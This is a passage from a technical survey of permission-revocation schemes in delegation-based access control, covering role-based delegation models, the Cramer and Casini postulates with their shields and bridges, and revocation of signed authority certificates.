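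Another possible rule is *time-takes-precedence*, under which the newer record overrides the older one. Any new grant to D would then defeat A's prohibition, so the revocation would not be resilient, as Cramer and colleagues observe. A further policy marks each record as strong or weak, though these terms have a different meaning in the dominance dimension. Strong records override weak ones, and the system does not allow two strong records to conflict. If two weak records conflict, the prohibition prevails.

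### Forbidding someone who has no grant

A principal can issue a prohibition against somebody who has never held the permission, whereas a delete requires an existing grant. Cramer and Casini call this a *denial*, and distinguish it from a revocation, which removes rights that the target already has. The record is the same in both cases, and they use "revocation" for both to match the earlier literature.

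Suppose A hears that a newcomer, G, is untrustworthy, and issues a prohibition before anyone has granted G anything. If prohibitions take precedence, nobody can admit G until the prohibition is withdrawn. If positive grants take precedence, a weak prohibition achieves almost nothing, since it blocks only a grant that A could have chosen not to make. A strong prohibition, as the NP-completeness paper describes it, would also block grants to G from C and D, who depend on A, but B could still admit G.

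The 2019 code does not support denials. It records A's prohibition, but the rules that make grants inactive are triggered by a revocation and do not check the recorded prohibition afterwards. If no grant to G is on record when A acts, nothing becomes inactive, and a later grant to G would work even if it came from A. In the 2014 code by Cramer and colleagues, the test for an active chain checks the prohibition each time, so a later grant from A to G would have no effect.

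## Who may revoke: role-based delegation and grant dependency

The deletes described so far start with a principal withdrawing a grant they made. In the graph of eight grants, D granted access to F. If A wants F to lose access, A has no grant to F to delete. A can perform a global delete on D, but then D loses access too, even if A has no complaint about D. If revocation were grant-independent, A could withdraw D→F without affecting D's access.

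The distinction between grant-dependent and grant-independent revocation comes from research on roles. A *role* is a job title or job function, such as professor or project leader. In role-based access control, permissions belong to roles, and people get permissions by becoming members of a role. Roles can form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles junior to it. If the director role is senior to the project leader role, a director is an *implicit* member of the project leader role, even though nobody assigned her to it.

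Normally a security officer assigns people to roles. Role-based delegation lets members of a role add others to it, so a chairperson who goes away can make a colleague a member of the chairperson role. *Original members* got the role from the security officer, and *delegated members* got it from another member.

### The delegator alone, or any original member

*A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions* (Barka and Sandhu, 2000) uses grant-independent revocation in its basic model. Any original member of a role may remove any delegated member, regardless of who delegated the role to that person. Grant-dependent revocation, where only the delegator may remove the delegated member, is one of the extensions.

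The main advantage of the grant-independent rule is speed, because any original member can immediately remove a delegated member who behaves badly. *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, by Barka and Sandhu, points out that under the grant-dependent rule everybody has to wait for the delegator, which could take a long time. The disadvantage of the grant-independent rule is friction, since one original member may remove somebody whom another still needs. Barka's 2002 dissertation of the same title adds that the delegator can no longer track and control the behavior of the person he brought in.

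Grant-dependent revocation avoids these conflicts, but Barka and Sandhu expected it to add a great deal of complexity. The system has to record who delegated to whom, and it needs rules for delegators who lose the role themselves and for people who received the role from two delegators. This argument is weaker in an ownership-based system, which records every grantor anyway, so the choice there is mostly between faster revocation and fewer conflicts.

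In the basic model, every delegation also has a time limit and expires automatically. This removes the need to find the delegator, but a delegated member can do a lot of harm before the time runs out, and the limit is easy to set too long or too short. Barka and Sandhu therefore let original members revoke a delegation before it expires.

People can also lose a delegated role because of a decision about a different role. Barka and Sandhu describe a case in which Alice delegates role *a* to Bob, an original member of role *b*, and Bob delegates *a* to Charlie. If Bob loses *b*, he also loses *a*, and so does Charlie. An administrator who removes Bob from *b* can therefore end Charlie's access without knowing that Charlie had any. A rooted chain cannot represent this because it records only who granted the permission, and Bob's eligibility also depended on his membership in *b*.

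### Eight types without prohibitions

*A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation* (Zhang, Ahn and Chu, 2003) extended this work to role hierarchies and to delegations that members can pass on. Its model, RDM2000, has no prohibitions, so grant dependency replaces resilience. The three dimensions again give eight types of revocation, but not the same eight as the 2001 schemes.

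Zhang and colleagues call global revocation *cascading* and local revocation *non-cascading*. The person who revokes chooses the type, for example "weak cascading grant-dependent". A delegation with a time limit must also specify which type of revocation applies when it expires. In their prototype for police departments, a lead officer gives a reserve officer a role for 30 days and selects weak non-cascading grant-dependent revocation in advance.

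Their main example is set in a police department with two projects. John, the director (DIR), wants Cathy and her staff to help with the first project. He makes Cathy a project leader (PL1), and she makes Mark and Lewis collaborators on that project (PC1). John also makes David a collaborator on the second project (PC2).

```
John (DIR) ---> Cathy (PL1) ---> Mark (PC1)
     |               |
     |               +---------> Lewis (PC1)
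     |
     +--------> David (PC2)
```

Each arrow is a delegation. A *delegation path* leads from an original member to a delegated one, so Mark's path is John, Cathy, Mark. Zhang and colleagues list who may revoke whom in this tree:

| Person to remove | Grant-dependent | Grant-independent |
|---|---|---|
| Cathy, from PL1 | John | John |
| David, from PC2 | John | John |
| Mark, from PC1 | Cathy | Cathy or John |
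| Lewis, from PC1 | Cathy | Cathy or John |

Here the grant-independent rule adds only John's power to remove Mark and Lewis, whom Cathy admitted. (A human supervising a tree of AI agents would be in John's position.)

Under the grant-dependent rule, John can still revoke Cathy's role with a cascading revocation, and Mark and Lewis then lose theirs. In RDM2000, this counts as one explicit revocation, of Cathy, followed by implicit revocations of everyone below her. The implicit ones are grant-independent even if the explicit one was grant-dependent. The grant-dependent rule therefore limits whom John may target but not how far the revocation spreads, so he can't remove Mark while keeping Cathy.

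### Colleagues or predecessors

Zhang and colleagues define grant-independent revocation in two ways. Their prose definition allows any original user of the delegating role to revoke, while their formal rule allows anyone earlier in the delegation path to do so. Deloris, an original project leader on the first project who has no part in the tree, may therefore revoke under the prose definition but not under the formal rule.

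Cathy was acting as a project leader when she admitted Mark. Under the prose definition, Deloris may remove Mark because she is an original member of that role, and John may because a director is implicitly a project leader. Taken literally, the definition does not let Cathy remove him, even though she made the delegation, because she is only a delegated project leader. Under the path rule, Cathy and John may remove Mark, but Deloris may not. The table above follows the path rule.

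The formal rule for checking a revocation request leaves unclear who may revoke. As printed, it requires the revoker to have an active role and someone to be in the target's delegation path, but it doesn't require them to be the same person. Read literally, it would let almost anyone revoke. This is probably a mistake. Requiring the revoker to be in the path would produce the rule in the table, but the explanation below the formula again refers to "any original user".

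The prose definition is closer to Barka and Sandhu's idea and preserves more of the advantage they claimed for it. If Cathy abuses her role while John is away, another director could remove her under the prose definition. Deloris could not, because John delegated as director, a role that doesn't include her. Under the path rule, only John can remove Cathy, so for her the grant-independent rule is no faster than the grant-dependent one. But the path rule creates less friction, because Mark can lose his role only through people whose decisions led to his having it.

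The path rule also assumes a single path. In the graph of eight grants, C has two rooted chains, and D is on only one of them. If everyone on any chain may revoke, D may revoke C→E. If revokers must be on every chain, only H, A and C may revoke it. The second version seems more natural, because C depends on exactly these principals and would keep the delegation right without D.

### Another meaning of "strong"

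In the 2001 classification, a strong revocation removes grants made to the target by other grantors who depend on the revoker, whereas in RDM2000 it removes the target from senior roles.

Suppose Cathy, already a delegated project leader, also receives the director role by delegation. If John performs a weak revocation of her project leader role, she still has all its permissions, because a director inherits them. A strong revocation removes her from both roles, so she loses every permission that the director role added, including those for the second project, even if John only wanted to remove her from the first. The 2001 version is less drastic, since it removes additional grants of one permission and leaves the target's other permissions alone.

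The original meaning of strong revocation is of little use in RDM2000, because users cannot receive a role they already belong to. *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation* (Zhang, Ahn and Chu, 2001), which presents the first version of the model, explains that this rule prevents cycles. The rule also means that nobody holds the same role from two delegators, so if Cathy is still a project leader after John revokes that role, she must have a more senior one. Both kinds of strong revocation thus deal with a user who has kept the permission by another route, which is a grant from someone else in the original meaning and a more senior role in RDM2000.

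A strong revocation in RDM2000 consists of several weak ones, and John needs authority for each. The revocations from senior roles count as grant-independent, even if he chose a type called grant-dependent. If a different director had given Cathy the director role, John would not be in the path of that delegation, so he could not revoke it under the path rule. Zhang and colleagues warn that a strong revocation may have no effect if one of the revocations from senior roles fails.

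The original kind of dominance can still arise in role-based systems that allow several delegators. In Barka's example, Alice and Dave have both made Bob a project leader. If Alice revokes Bob's membership, he keeps the one from Dave, as he would after a weak delete. But if Dave himself got the role from Alice, Bob loses both memberships, which is what a strong delete would do. (Barka's model otherwise rules out passing on a delegated role, so this second case does not quite fit it.)

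Barka says that Bob loses the role entirely only if both Alice and Dave revoke it. This is hard to reconcile with his rule that any original member may revoke a delegated membership, since Alice should then be able to revoke Dave's delegation too. Perhaps she can, but only with a separate revocation. Grant dependency would then determine whether Alice may revoke Dave's delegation, and dominance whether it is also removed when she revokes her own.

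### Taking over the revoked person's delegations

If John removes Cathy with a weak non-cascading revocation, Mark and Lewis keep their roles, but Cathy, who delegated those roles to them, is gone. Zhang and colleagues call this a "hole" in the delegation tree. As a possible solution, they suggest that the system replace Cathy's two delegations with delegations of the same roles from John.

The result is the same as for a weak local delete. In a weak local delete, however, the system issues replacement grants only if the target has lost the delegation right, and the target may still hold that right from a second grantor. Cathy cannot have a second delegator for the same role, so the system can transfer her delegations without this check.

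When people other than the delegator may revoke, takeover can also remove someone else's power to revoke. Suppose a policy allowed Mark to pass his role on to another officer, Nina, and John then removed Mark with a non-cascading grant-independent revocation. John would take over the delegation to Nina, and her path would change from John, Cathy, Mark, Nina to John, Nina. Cathy would no longer be in Nina's path, so she would lose the power to remove Nina even though nobody had revoked anything of Cathy's. This would not happen if the person directly above Mark took over the delegation instead of the revoker.

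Shortening a path can also weaken limits on further delegation. RDM2000 lets a policy set a maximum *delegation depth*, which counts the steps from the original member. Mark starts at depth two, but moves to depth one if John removes Cathy and replaces her as Mark's delegator. If the maximum is two, the limit prevents Mark from delegating the role before the revocation but not afterwards. He must still satisfy the other rules, including that his own delegation allows him to pass the role on.

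### Eager and lazy enforcement

A cascading revocation can affect many people, and Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to carry it out. *Eager* enforcement removes everyone at once. When John revokes Cathy's role, the system searches the delegation paths and removes Mark and Lewis as well. Zhang and colleagues consider this difficult in a distributed system because of the computation involved.

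*Lazy* enforcement removes only Cathy at first. When Mark next tries to activate his role, the system checks each membership in his path. It finds that Cathy is no longer a project leader, rejects the path and removes Mark. The prototype makes this check when a user logs in and chooses which roles to activate.

Under the lazy approach, John's revocation is fast however many people Cathy admitted, but the system must check every activation of a delegated role. In a tree, this check is short because Mark has only one path and a policy can limit its length. In the graph of eight grants, E might still have a working chain after another breaks, so the system would have to look for any rooted chain that still works before rejecting E.

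Zhang and colleagues claim that the delay does not allow timing attacks, because the system validates a membership whenever the user activates the role. This validation stops Mark if he logs in after the revocation, but not if he activated the role beforehand and is still logged in. Their access rule checks only that the role is active in the session and includes the permission, without checking the path again. To stop Mark immediately, the system would also have to end his session or check the path at every access.

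Lazy enforcement can also change the outcome if John restores Cathy's role before Mark logs in again. Under eager enforcement, Mark has already lost his role, and Cathy must delegate it to him again. Under lazy enforcement, a system that checks only whether Cathy is currently a project leader would accept Mark's path, so the cascading revocation would have worked like a temporary suspension. To prevent this, the system must record the revocation of Cathy's earlier membership and treat the new one as separate.

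### How many combinations?

Propagation, dominance, resilience and grant dependency each have two options, which gives 16 combinations. Zhang and colleagues criticize the 2001 classification for not covering grant-independent revocation, but their own model leaves out prohibitions. If we ignore the different meanings of "strong", the two models' lists of revocation types share the four types in which the grantor deletes a grant, and together they cover 12 of the 16 combinations.

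The four missing types combine a negative revocation with the grant-independent rule. John could use one to suspend Mark during an investigation and later lift the suspension, without removing Cathy or deleting her delegation. Cramer and colleagues' strong prohibition is similar, since A could use one against F to block the grant from D, who depends on A. Treating the two meanings of "strong" as separate dimensions would double the total to 32.

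Abassi and Guemara El Fatmi (2013), in *Delegation Management Modeling in a Security Policy based Environment*, also count sixteen schemes, but theirs are different. They keep propagation and dominance and leave out resilience, because their delegations concern only positive permissions. They do not include grant dependency either, and define revocation as something the grantor does. They add three dimensions:

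- *Monotonicity* concerns whether the grantor kept the permission when delegating it. If he did, revocation deletes the recipient's permission. If he transferred it, revocation gives it back to him.
- *Multiplicity* concerns whether the revocation affects one recipient of a delegation or all of them.
- *Affiliation* concerns what triggers the revocation: a request from the grantor, a violated condition such as an expired date, or the grantor's own loss of the permission.

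Only revocations that the grantor requests combine with the other dimensions (propagation, dominance, monotonicity and multiplicity) to give the sixteen schemes. The other two triggers cause automatic revocations.

In Abassi and Guemara El Fatmi's model, as in the 2001 classification, a "strong" revocation overrides other people's grants, but the test for who can override whom is different. The model ranks grantors in a hierarchy, and a higher-ranked grantor can override a lower-ranked one. In the 2001 classification, A can override D because D got the permission through A. With a separate ranking, A might also override B, whose permission did not come through A.

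The trigger that automatically revokes a grantor's delegations when he loses the permission conflicts with local revocation. In one example, a professor revokes an assistant's permission with a weak local delete, and the people the assistant admitted keep theirs, with the professor as their new grantor if necessary. But the assistant has lost a permission that he delegated, so the trigger should revoke it from everyone he admitted. The professor must therefore take over these grants before the assistant loses the permission, or the local revocation will become a global one.

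## Faults in the eight schemes and a repaired framework

Cramer and Casini raise four objections to the 2001 definitions. The faults mostly appear when two people act at about the same time, or when a revoker later turns out to be untrustworthy, so someone who works through a single revocation at a time can easily miss them.

### When the order of two actions matters

Suppose A has granted C the permission, D is about to grant C the same permission, and A is about to perform a strong global delete on D. If A acts first, D can no longer grant anything, and C keeps the grant from A. If D acts first, A's delete removes D's grant to C and then, on the broad reading, A's own grant to C, so C loses access.

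A delete is not resilient, so the timing of a grant *to* D should matter, because only a grant made after the delete restores D's access. But a global revocation should remove whatever depends on D's grants, so, as Cramer and Casini argue, the timing of a grant *by* D should make no difference.

The fault also lets D sabotage the revocation. If D expects the owner, H, to perform a strong global delete, D can first grant the permission to everyone else. H's revocation then deletes all of D's grants and, because nobody is independent of H, every other grant to the same people, leaving only H with access.

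Strong local negatives have a similar fault. Suppose H wants to block D but keep the people D admitted, while A wants to withdraw the grant to D with a weak global delete. If H acts first, the system gives F a replacement grant from H, and F keeps access after A's delete. If A acts first, the system deletes D→F, so there is no grant for H's revocation to replace, and F loses access.

A delete should leave no trace of the grant, but when H acts first, F's access is such a trace, since F has a grant from H only because A→D was still on record at that moment. The order would rightly matter if the other action were a new grant by D, because a local revocation preserves only the grants that its target made earlier, but here the other action is A's.

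### Suspensions and discredited revokers

A weak resilient revocation is contradictory, because other people can grant the permission again. Hagström and colleagues defended weak negatives as a way to suspend someone temporarily.

Cramer and Casini reply that changing the delete would be better. If a weak global delete erased only A→D and left D→C and D→F on record as inactive grants, A could end the suspension by granting D the permission again, so weak negatives would have no purpose.

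This would also repair a fault that Ambrossio (2017) describes in *Non-Monotonic Logics for Access Control*. The effect of a non-resilient revocation should disappear once somebody grants the permission again, but after the 2001 version of global delete, F does not regain access when D does.

The drawback of this change is that D's old grants stay on record indefinitely, and a grant to D years later would revive them. The change also violates the connectivity property, since D→F remains on record when D has no rooted chain of any kind.

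Cramer and Casini object to strong deletes because their effects outlast the authority of the person who made them. Suppose H gives B a special right to revoke other people's grants, and B uses it to delete A's grant to D. H later finds that B acted in bad faith and takes the right away. D still has no access, because the system has erased A's grant, and someone must grant D the permission again. If B had issued a prohibition instead, the system could have deactivated it when B lost the right, and A's grant would have worked again. Cramer and Casini therefore want every revocation that overrides other people's grants to use a prohibition.

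However, the 2001 framework does not allow prohibitions to become inactive, because Hagström and colleagues wanted to prevent a revocation from giving anyone more access. But they did allow revocations to delete prohibitions, which can have the same effect. Suppose prohibitions take precedence, H has given B the right to issue them, and B has forbidden F the permission. If H withdraws B's right with a delete, the system also deletes B's prohibition and F regains access, whereas if H uses a negative revocation, the prohibition stays and F remains without access. H's choice should determine how easily B can get the right back, and it is hard to see why it should affect F.

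### Three levels of dominance

In the 2001 framework, the effect of a revocation also depends on whether the system as a whole gives precedence to grants or prohibitions. Ambrossio objects that this should be part of the revoker's choice. The repaired framework therefore keeps weak and strong revocations and adds a third, higher level of dominance, the *overriding* revocation, which blocks every grant to the target, whoever made it.

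The papers call the top level "strong" and the middle one "predecessor-takes-precedence". The 2001 classification already uses "strong" for the middle level, so "overriding" is a clearer name for the top one.

Anyone with the delegation right may make weak and strong revocations. Overriding revocations require a separate right, which the papers call the *strong revocation right*. The source of authority can give this right to selected principals and allow them to pass it on. Requiring a separate right removes the main danger of letting prohibitions take precedence, that C could shut out A, from whom C got the permission. C can now do this only if somebody has given C the overriding right. A principal with that right can override even H's grant to A, but nobody can use it against H. If C abuses the right, H can take it away, and C's prohibitions become inactive.

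### Choosing a scheme from the revoker's reasons

Cramer, Ambrossio and Van Hertum (2015), in *A Logic of Trust for Reasoning about Delegation and Revocation*, proposed an earlier version of this framework, together with a way to test it. They start from the reasons why people revoke permissions. Ambrossio illustrates these with four cases:

| What the revoker knows | The revoker's attitude | Suitable revocation |
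|---|---|---|
| The target leaked information | firmly distrusts the target | strong global resilient |
| The target is leaving for a rival company, but has never misused any rights | distrusts the target from now on, but trusts the grants already made | strong local resilient |
| There is a rumour that the target took a bribe | distrusts the target, but may be wrong | strong global non-resilient |
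| The revoker no longer remembers who the target is | neither trusts nor distrusts the target | weak global delete |

In the first three cases, a revoker with the overriding right would also make the corresponding overriding revocation. In the fourth, the revoker tells the other users about the rumour and relies on them to readmit the target only if they know it is false.

*Trust Delegation Logic* expresses these attitudes as formulas. If we leave out times and the type of access, Tⱼ means that j is trustworthy. The formula BᵢTⱼ means that i believes this but thinks the justification might be wrong, while KᵢTⱼ means that i believes it strongly and considers the justification correct. The logic can then distinguish a lack of trust from distrust. The revoker who has forgotten the target has no belief either way, the one who heard the rumour has the weak belief Bᵢ¬Tⱼ, and the one who caught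 the target leaking has the strong belief Kᵢ¬Tⱼ.

A grant corresponds to a public announcement of trust. When H gives A the delegation right, H announces trust in A's judgment about who else deserves the permission. If A trusts D's judgment and D considers F trustworthy, H is committed to trusting F, even without knowing F. The logic represents a local revocation by limiting trust in D's judgment to judgments made before a certain time.

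A framework should give a principal access exactly when the source of authority believes, directly or through others, that the principal is trustworthy. Cramer, Ambrossio and Van Hertum report that their 2015 framework passes this test and that the 2001 definitions fail it.

Passing a test based on this logic is convincing only to the extent that the logic captures what people want from a revocation. It may not, since Cramer and Casini describe it as highly complex, with many design choices that are open to question. They therefore propose simpler tests, one of which reveals a fault in the 2015 framework (Cramer was also that paper's main author) that had not been found using the logic.

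### Four postulates

The method comes from social choice theory, which studies voting systems by stating properties that a good system should have and checking which systems have them. Cramer and Casini call these properties *postulates*. They treat a revocation framework as a function F that takes a chronological sequence Π of grants and revocations and outputs F(Π), the set of principals who then have access. Π ⊕ a is Π followed by the action a.

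In the expression revoke(i, j, π, d, p, r), i revokes permission π from j with dominance d, propagation p and resilience r. Propagation is L (local) or G (global), and resilience is N (non-resilient) or R (resilient).

*Locality* requires that a local revocation affect nobody's access except the target's:

F(Π ⊕ revoke(i, j, π, d, L, r)) ∪ {j} = F(Π) ∪ {j}

Adding j to both sides means that the equation ignores whether the target has access.

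*Resilience Indifference* requires resilient and non-resilient revocations to have the same immediate result, because they should differ only in their effect on later grants. If a is a revocation with r = N, and a′ is the same revocation with r = R, then:

F(Π ⊕ a) = F(Π ⊕ a′)

*Access from Revocation* requires that no revocation give anyone new access, unless it takes away somebody's overriding right. For every other revocation a:

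F(Π ⊕ a) ⊆ F(Π)

The exception is necessary because people should regain access when the person who overrode their grants loses the right to do so.

*Timing Indifference* requires that swapping two consecutive actions a and b make no difference, either immediately or after any further actions Π₂:

F(Π₁ ⊕ a ⊕ b ⊕ Π₂) = F(Π₁ ⊕ b ⊕ a ⊕ Π₂)

The paper states four conditions under which the order of two actions must not matter. Together they allow two exceptions. The order may matter if one action is a local revocation and its target performs the other, since a local revocation preserves the target's earlier grants but not later ones. It may also matter if one action is a non-resilient revocation and both actions have the same target, since a later grant to that target should succeed.

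A's strong global delete on D and D's grant to C fall under neither exception, because the revocation is global and the two actions have different targets. Their order should therefore make no difference, but in the 2001 framework it does.

Cramer and Casini also cite their example of a strong local negative as a violation, but it falls under the exception for non-resilient revocations because A's delete has the same target as H's revocation. The example becomes a real violation if H instead performs both a strong local negative on D and a weak global delete on A. If H blocks D first, F receives a replacement grant from H and keeps access when A loses the permission. If H removes A first, F loses access along with A, C and D, leaving no grant to replace.

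The repaired framework has three stages. *Dom* has the three levels of dominance, *DR* adds non-resilient prohibitions, and *DPR* adds local revocations. "Trivially" in the table means that a framework has no revocations that the postulate could apply to.

| Framework | Locality | Resilience Indifference | Access from Revocation | Timing Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, grants take precedence | yes | yes | yes | no |
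| 2001, prohibitions take precedence | yes | no | yes | no |
| 2015 | yes | yes | yes | only for global revocations |
| Dom | trivially | trivially | yes | yes |
| DR | trivially | yes | yes | yes |
| DPR | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Resilience Indifference fails in the case where H takes away B's right to issue prohibitions and F's access depends on whether H uses a delete or a negative.

The 2015 framework may do worse than the table shows. Under the definition Ambrossio prints, the revoker in a local revocation copies all of the target's grants, including inactive ones. If A deletes D's permission and H then performs a local revocation on D, H would issue a copy of D→F and F would regain access, which would violate Locality and Access from Revocation. Cramer and Casini presumably assume that the revoker copies only active grants.

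### Working out which grants are active

The repaired framework stores grants and prohibitions and computes who has access. In Dom, a grant k→j is active if it satisfies three conditions:

1. No active overriding prohibition applies to j.
2. A chain of grants leads from the source of authority through k to j, every grantor in it has the necessary right, and no active overriding prohibition blocks any of these grants.
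3. Nobody in that chain has issued a strong prohibition against someone later in it.

The third condition also repairs a fault that is not among the four objections. Suppose E has granted the permission to a new principal, G, and B and C have each issued a strong prohibition against G. Under the 2001 definition, neither prohibition blocks E→G, because E is independent of B through C and independent of C through B. G therefore has access even though every chain to G contains a principal who has prohibited G's access. Cramer and colleagues regard this as a serious security threat. The third condition removes the threat because it applies to each chain as a whole instead of testing independence from one revoker at a time.

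### Shields

Strong and overriding revocations now always use prohibitions, but a non-resilient prohibition must not block later grants. The 2015 framework put a time stamp on every record and compared the dates. Cramer and Casini replace the time stamps with *shields*. A shield links a grant to an earlier non-resilient prohibition against the same target and stops that prohibition from affecting the grant. Whenever someone makes a grant to j, the system adds a shield against each non-resilient prohibition that j is already under.

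Suppose A hears a rumour about C and makes a strong global non-resilient revocation. Both of C's chains run through A, so A's prohibition blocks them both. D then finds out that the rumour is false and grants C the permission again. D→C is already on record, so the new grant only adds a shield:

| | A→C | D→C | C→E | Does C have access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revocation | active | active | active | yes |
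| After A's revocation | inactive | inactive | inactive | no |
| After D grants the permission again | inactive | active, with a shield | active | yes |

A→C has no shield, so it stays inactive until A grants the permission again. If A's revocation had been resilient, D's new grant would not have received a shield, and C would still have no access. Under a 2001 strong global delete, D's new grant would have restored C's access but not C→E, so E would have had only B's grant.

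The published rules need two corrections. The rule for adding shields covers only overriding prohibitions, although the definition of a shield also includes strong ones, as the example requires. The rules also lack a way to remove a shield. If the rumour about C started again and A repeated the revocation, the system would add a prohibition already on record, D's grant would keep its shield, and C would keep access. This would violate Resilience Indifference, because a resilient revocation at the same point would remove C's access. The system should either remove the old shields when A revokes again or treat the repeated prohibition as a new record. Time stamps avoid this problem, because the second prohibition would have a later date than D's grant.

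### Bridges

In the 2001 framework, a local revocation makes the revoker the new grantor of the people whom the target admitted. DPR instead uses a *bridge*, an extra node in the graph that takes the target's place in existing chains. When A performs a strong local resilient revocation on D, the system does the following:

1. It copies the grants that D has made, D→C and D→F, so that they also start from the bridge.
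2. It copies the grants that D has received, here A→D, so that they also lead to the bridge.
3. It records A's prohibition against D.

```
H -------> A ---> bridge ...> F
|          |        |
|          v        |
|          C <------+
|          |
|          v
+--> B --> E
```

D, whom A has blocked, does not appear in the diagram. A bridge cannot make grants or revocations, and it works only while the prohibition that created it is active. F's access now depends on the chain H→A→bridge→F instead of H→A→D→F.

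This makes the order of actions irrelevant in the example that violated Timing Indifference. If H blocks D locally and then removes A, the bridge loses its support and F loses access. If H removes A first, F loses access immediately, and the bridge H creates afterwards has no support.

Bridges also solve the problem of leftover replacement grants. In DPR, a later global revocation of D also applies to D's bridges, so F loses access if A first suspends D locally and then revokes D's permission globally. Since A never becomes F's grantor, the system has no replacement grant to label and remove when the suspension ends.

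The system copies the target's prohibitions as well as its grants to the bridge. Suppose B has the overriding right and has banned several people. If B changes jobs, H can withdraw the right locally, and the bans remain in force through the bridge. If B has been issuing bans maliciously, H can withdraw the right globally, and the bans become inactive.

The definition of bridges does not fully cover the weak local delete. A bridge works only while the matching prohibition is active, but a weak delete does not create a prohibition. The obvious fix is to let the bridge work until the revoker grants the permission again, but the paper does not specify this.

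With weak negatives gone, five combinations of dominance and resilience remain, each of which can be local or global. This gives ten types of revocation:

| Dominance | Resilience | Method | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | non-resilient | deletes the revoker's grant | local, global |
| strong | non-resilient | prohibition, with shields for later grants | local, global |
| strong | resilient | prohibition | local, global |
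| overriding | non-resilient | prohibition, with shields for later grants | local, global |
| overriding | resilient | prohibition | local, global |

### Undecided cases

The overriding right can lead to a paradox. Suppose H gives the right to A, and A passes it on to D. D then makes a global resilient revocation of all of A's rights, including the overriding right. If D's prohibition is active, A has no overriding right and cannot have passed it on to D, so D's prohibition is inactive. But if it is inactive, A still has the right, and so does D, which makes the prohibition active.

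The framework defines active grants and prohibitions inductively, and in this case the rules cannot establish whether D's prohibition is active. The same thing happens when two principals who each received the overriding right from H revoke it from each other, because each prohibition is active only if the other is not.

Cramer and Casini stipulate that "undecided" counts as false, so the principals directly affected have no access until someone resolves the conflict. This is the cautious choice, since access requires an active grant and the rules have not established one. The owner can also correct a mistaken refusal, but cannot undo what someone did with access they should not have had.

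The disadvantage is that D can use the paradox to cause an outage. A, C, D and F lose access, while E keeps it because of the grant from B. H can end the outage by revoking D's overriding right, which makes D's prohibition inactive and restores A's rights.

Ambrossio describes an alternative that prevents these cases. The system would not let a principal who holds the overriding right use it to revoke that same right from anyone their own right depends on. The general version of the rule forbids all loops of such revocations, including the one between two independent principals. The system would then have to check for loops before accepting a revocation, and might have to reject an urgent one.

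### Limits of the postulates

A framework can satisfy all four postulates without ever taking access away from anybody, because the postulates rule out certain side effects of revocation but don't require the target to lose the permission. For example, a system could record revocations but ignore them, so that access depends only on which grants people have made. Local revocations would then affect nobody else, resilient and non-resilient ones would have the same result, no revocation would give anyone new access, and the order of actions would make no difference. A system that always denies access to everyone but the owner would also satisfy the postulates.

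Cramer and Casini say they have not tried to formalize every expectation about revocation or to single out one framework. The trust logic goes further, because it determines exactly who should have access. The 2015 framework satisfies the logic's test, but DPR gives different results for some local revocations, so it fails the test in those cases. Either the logic or Timing Indifference must be wrong about them. Cramer and Casini suggest combining the two approaches in an improved version of the logic, but leave this to future work.

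The postulates also do not cover how long it takes to decide whether someone has access. Under the 2001 definition, this time grows at most with the square of the number of principals. Cramer and colleagues prove that the problem becomes *NP-complete* under the rule that nobody in a chain may have forbidden the permission to someone later in it. A proposed chain is easy to check, but no known algorithm can find one quickly in every case. DPR uses the same rule for strong resilient revocations, so deciding access in DPR is at least as hard.

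The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about access. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". In the corresponding graph, the first part of each chain represents a choice of value for every variable, and the second part represents a choice of one item from every clause. The principal for "a is true" issues prohibitions against all the principals for "not a", and vice versa. The last principal therefore has access exactly when the clauses can all be satisfied.

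The difficulty comes from the number of possible chains, so it helps to limit them. If no chain may contain more than m principals, the time grows at most with nᵐ, where n is the number of principals, which is manageable only for small m. A strict hierarchy, in which everyone has a single boss and only that boss may grant them the permission, works much better. Each principal has only one possible chain, and the time needed to check it grows at most with the square of its length. Anyone higher up may still issue a prohibition, so a quick reaction is possible even when the direct boss is unavailable.

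## Revocation when grants are signed certificates

The schemes so far all work on one set of records that the system can edit. With *certificates*, the grantor instead signs each grant and gives it to the recipient. When D grants F access, F receives a file with D's digital signature, which anyone can check against D's public key. To use the object, F presents this certificate together with those for H→A and A→D. The resource checks this chain, so the system doesn't need a table of who granted what to whom.

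A cannot erase a certificate that F holds, and may not know it exists. A can only publish a signed statement that declares a certificate void. Like a negative revocation, this adds a record and leaves the grant in place, but it has no effect until the resource receives the statement.

### Choosing how far back a revocation reaches

In *Revocation Schemes for Delegated Authorities*, Sadighi Firozabadi and Sergot (2002) applied the 2001 classification to a framework of *authority certificates*. Some of these certificates give access, and others give the authority to create privileges for other people. Their *Revocation in the privilege calculus* continues this work. The calculus is a logic program that uses the certificates and revocations to compute which privileges exist.

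Sadighi, in *Delegation, Authorisation management and Delegent*, distinguishes lending one's own privilege from creating one for someone else. If Alice lets Bob withdraw money from her bank account, he acts on her behalf and automatically loses the right when she loses hers. If Alice heads a department and gives Bob, a lecturer, permission to read exam results, he does not necessarily lose it when she changes jobs. She may not have been allowed to read the results herself. In the 2001 framework, by contrast, anyone with the delegation right also has access.

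Sadighi Firozabadi and Sergot say that resilience does not apply to their framework. This is probably because authority certificates create privileges but not prohibitions, so a revocation can void a certificate but can't stop someone with the necessary authority from issuing another.

They found propagation straightforward to specify. The calculus takes time into account, and the revoker chooses between cascading and non-cascading revocation by setting the time from which the revocation takes effect. Suppose, in the example of the department, that Alice becomes head in January, gives Bob his certificate in March, gives one to another lecturer, Ruth, in July, and changes jobs in September. A certificate is valid if its issuer had the authority to issue it at the time.

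| Alice's authority ends as of | Bob's certificate (March) | Ruth's certificate (July) |
|---|---|---|
| September | valid | valid |
| June | valid | void |
| January | void | void |

The September date gives a local revocation, and the January date gives a global one. June would be the right choice if somebody stole Alice's signing key that month. The 2001 classification has no name for the result of the June date, because Bob keeps his permission and Ruth loses hers.

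Dating the revocation also makes replacement grants unnecessary. Bob's certificate still has Alice's signature on it, and he needs no new grantor. If the university discovers in December that Alice had been selling access to exam results all year, it can revoke her authority again as of January, and this time Bob and Ruth lose their permissions. After a weak local delete, the replacement grants would have protected them.

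This works only if the dates are reliable. If the resource accepts the date on a certificate without checking it, Alice can sign one in October and date it March. A revoker who distrusts the target needs independent evidence of when each certificate was issued, such as a time stamp from a trusted service. Without it, the revoker must use the January date and revoke the good grants along with the bad.

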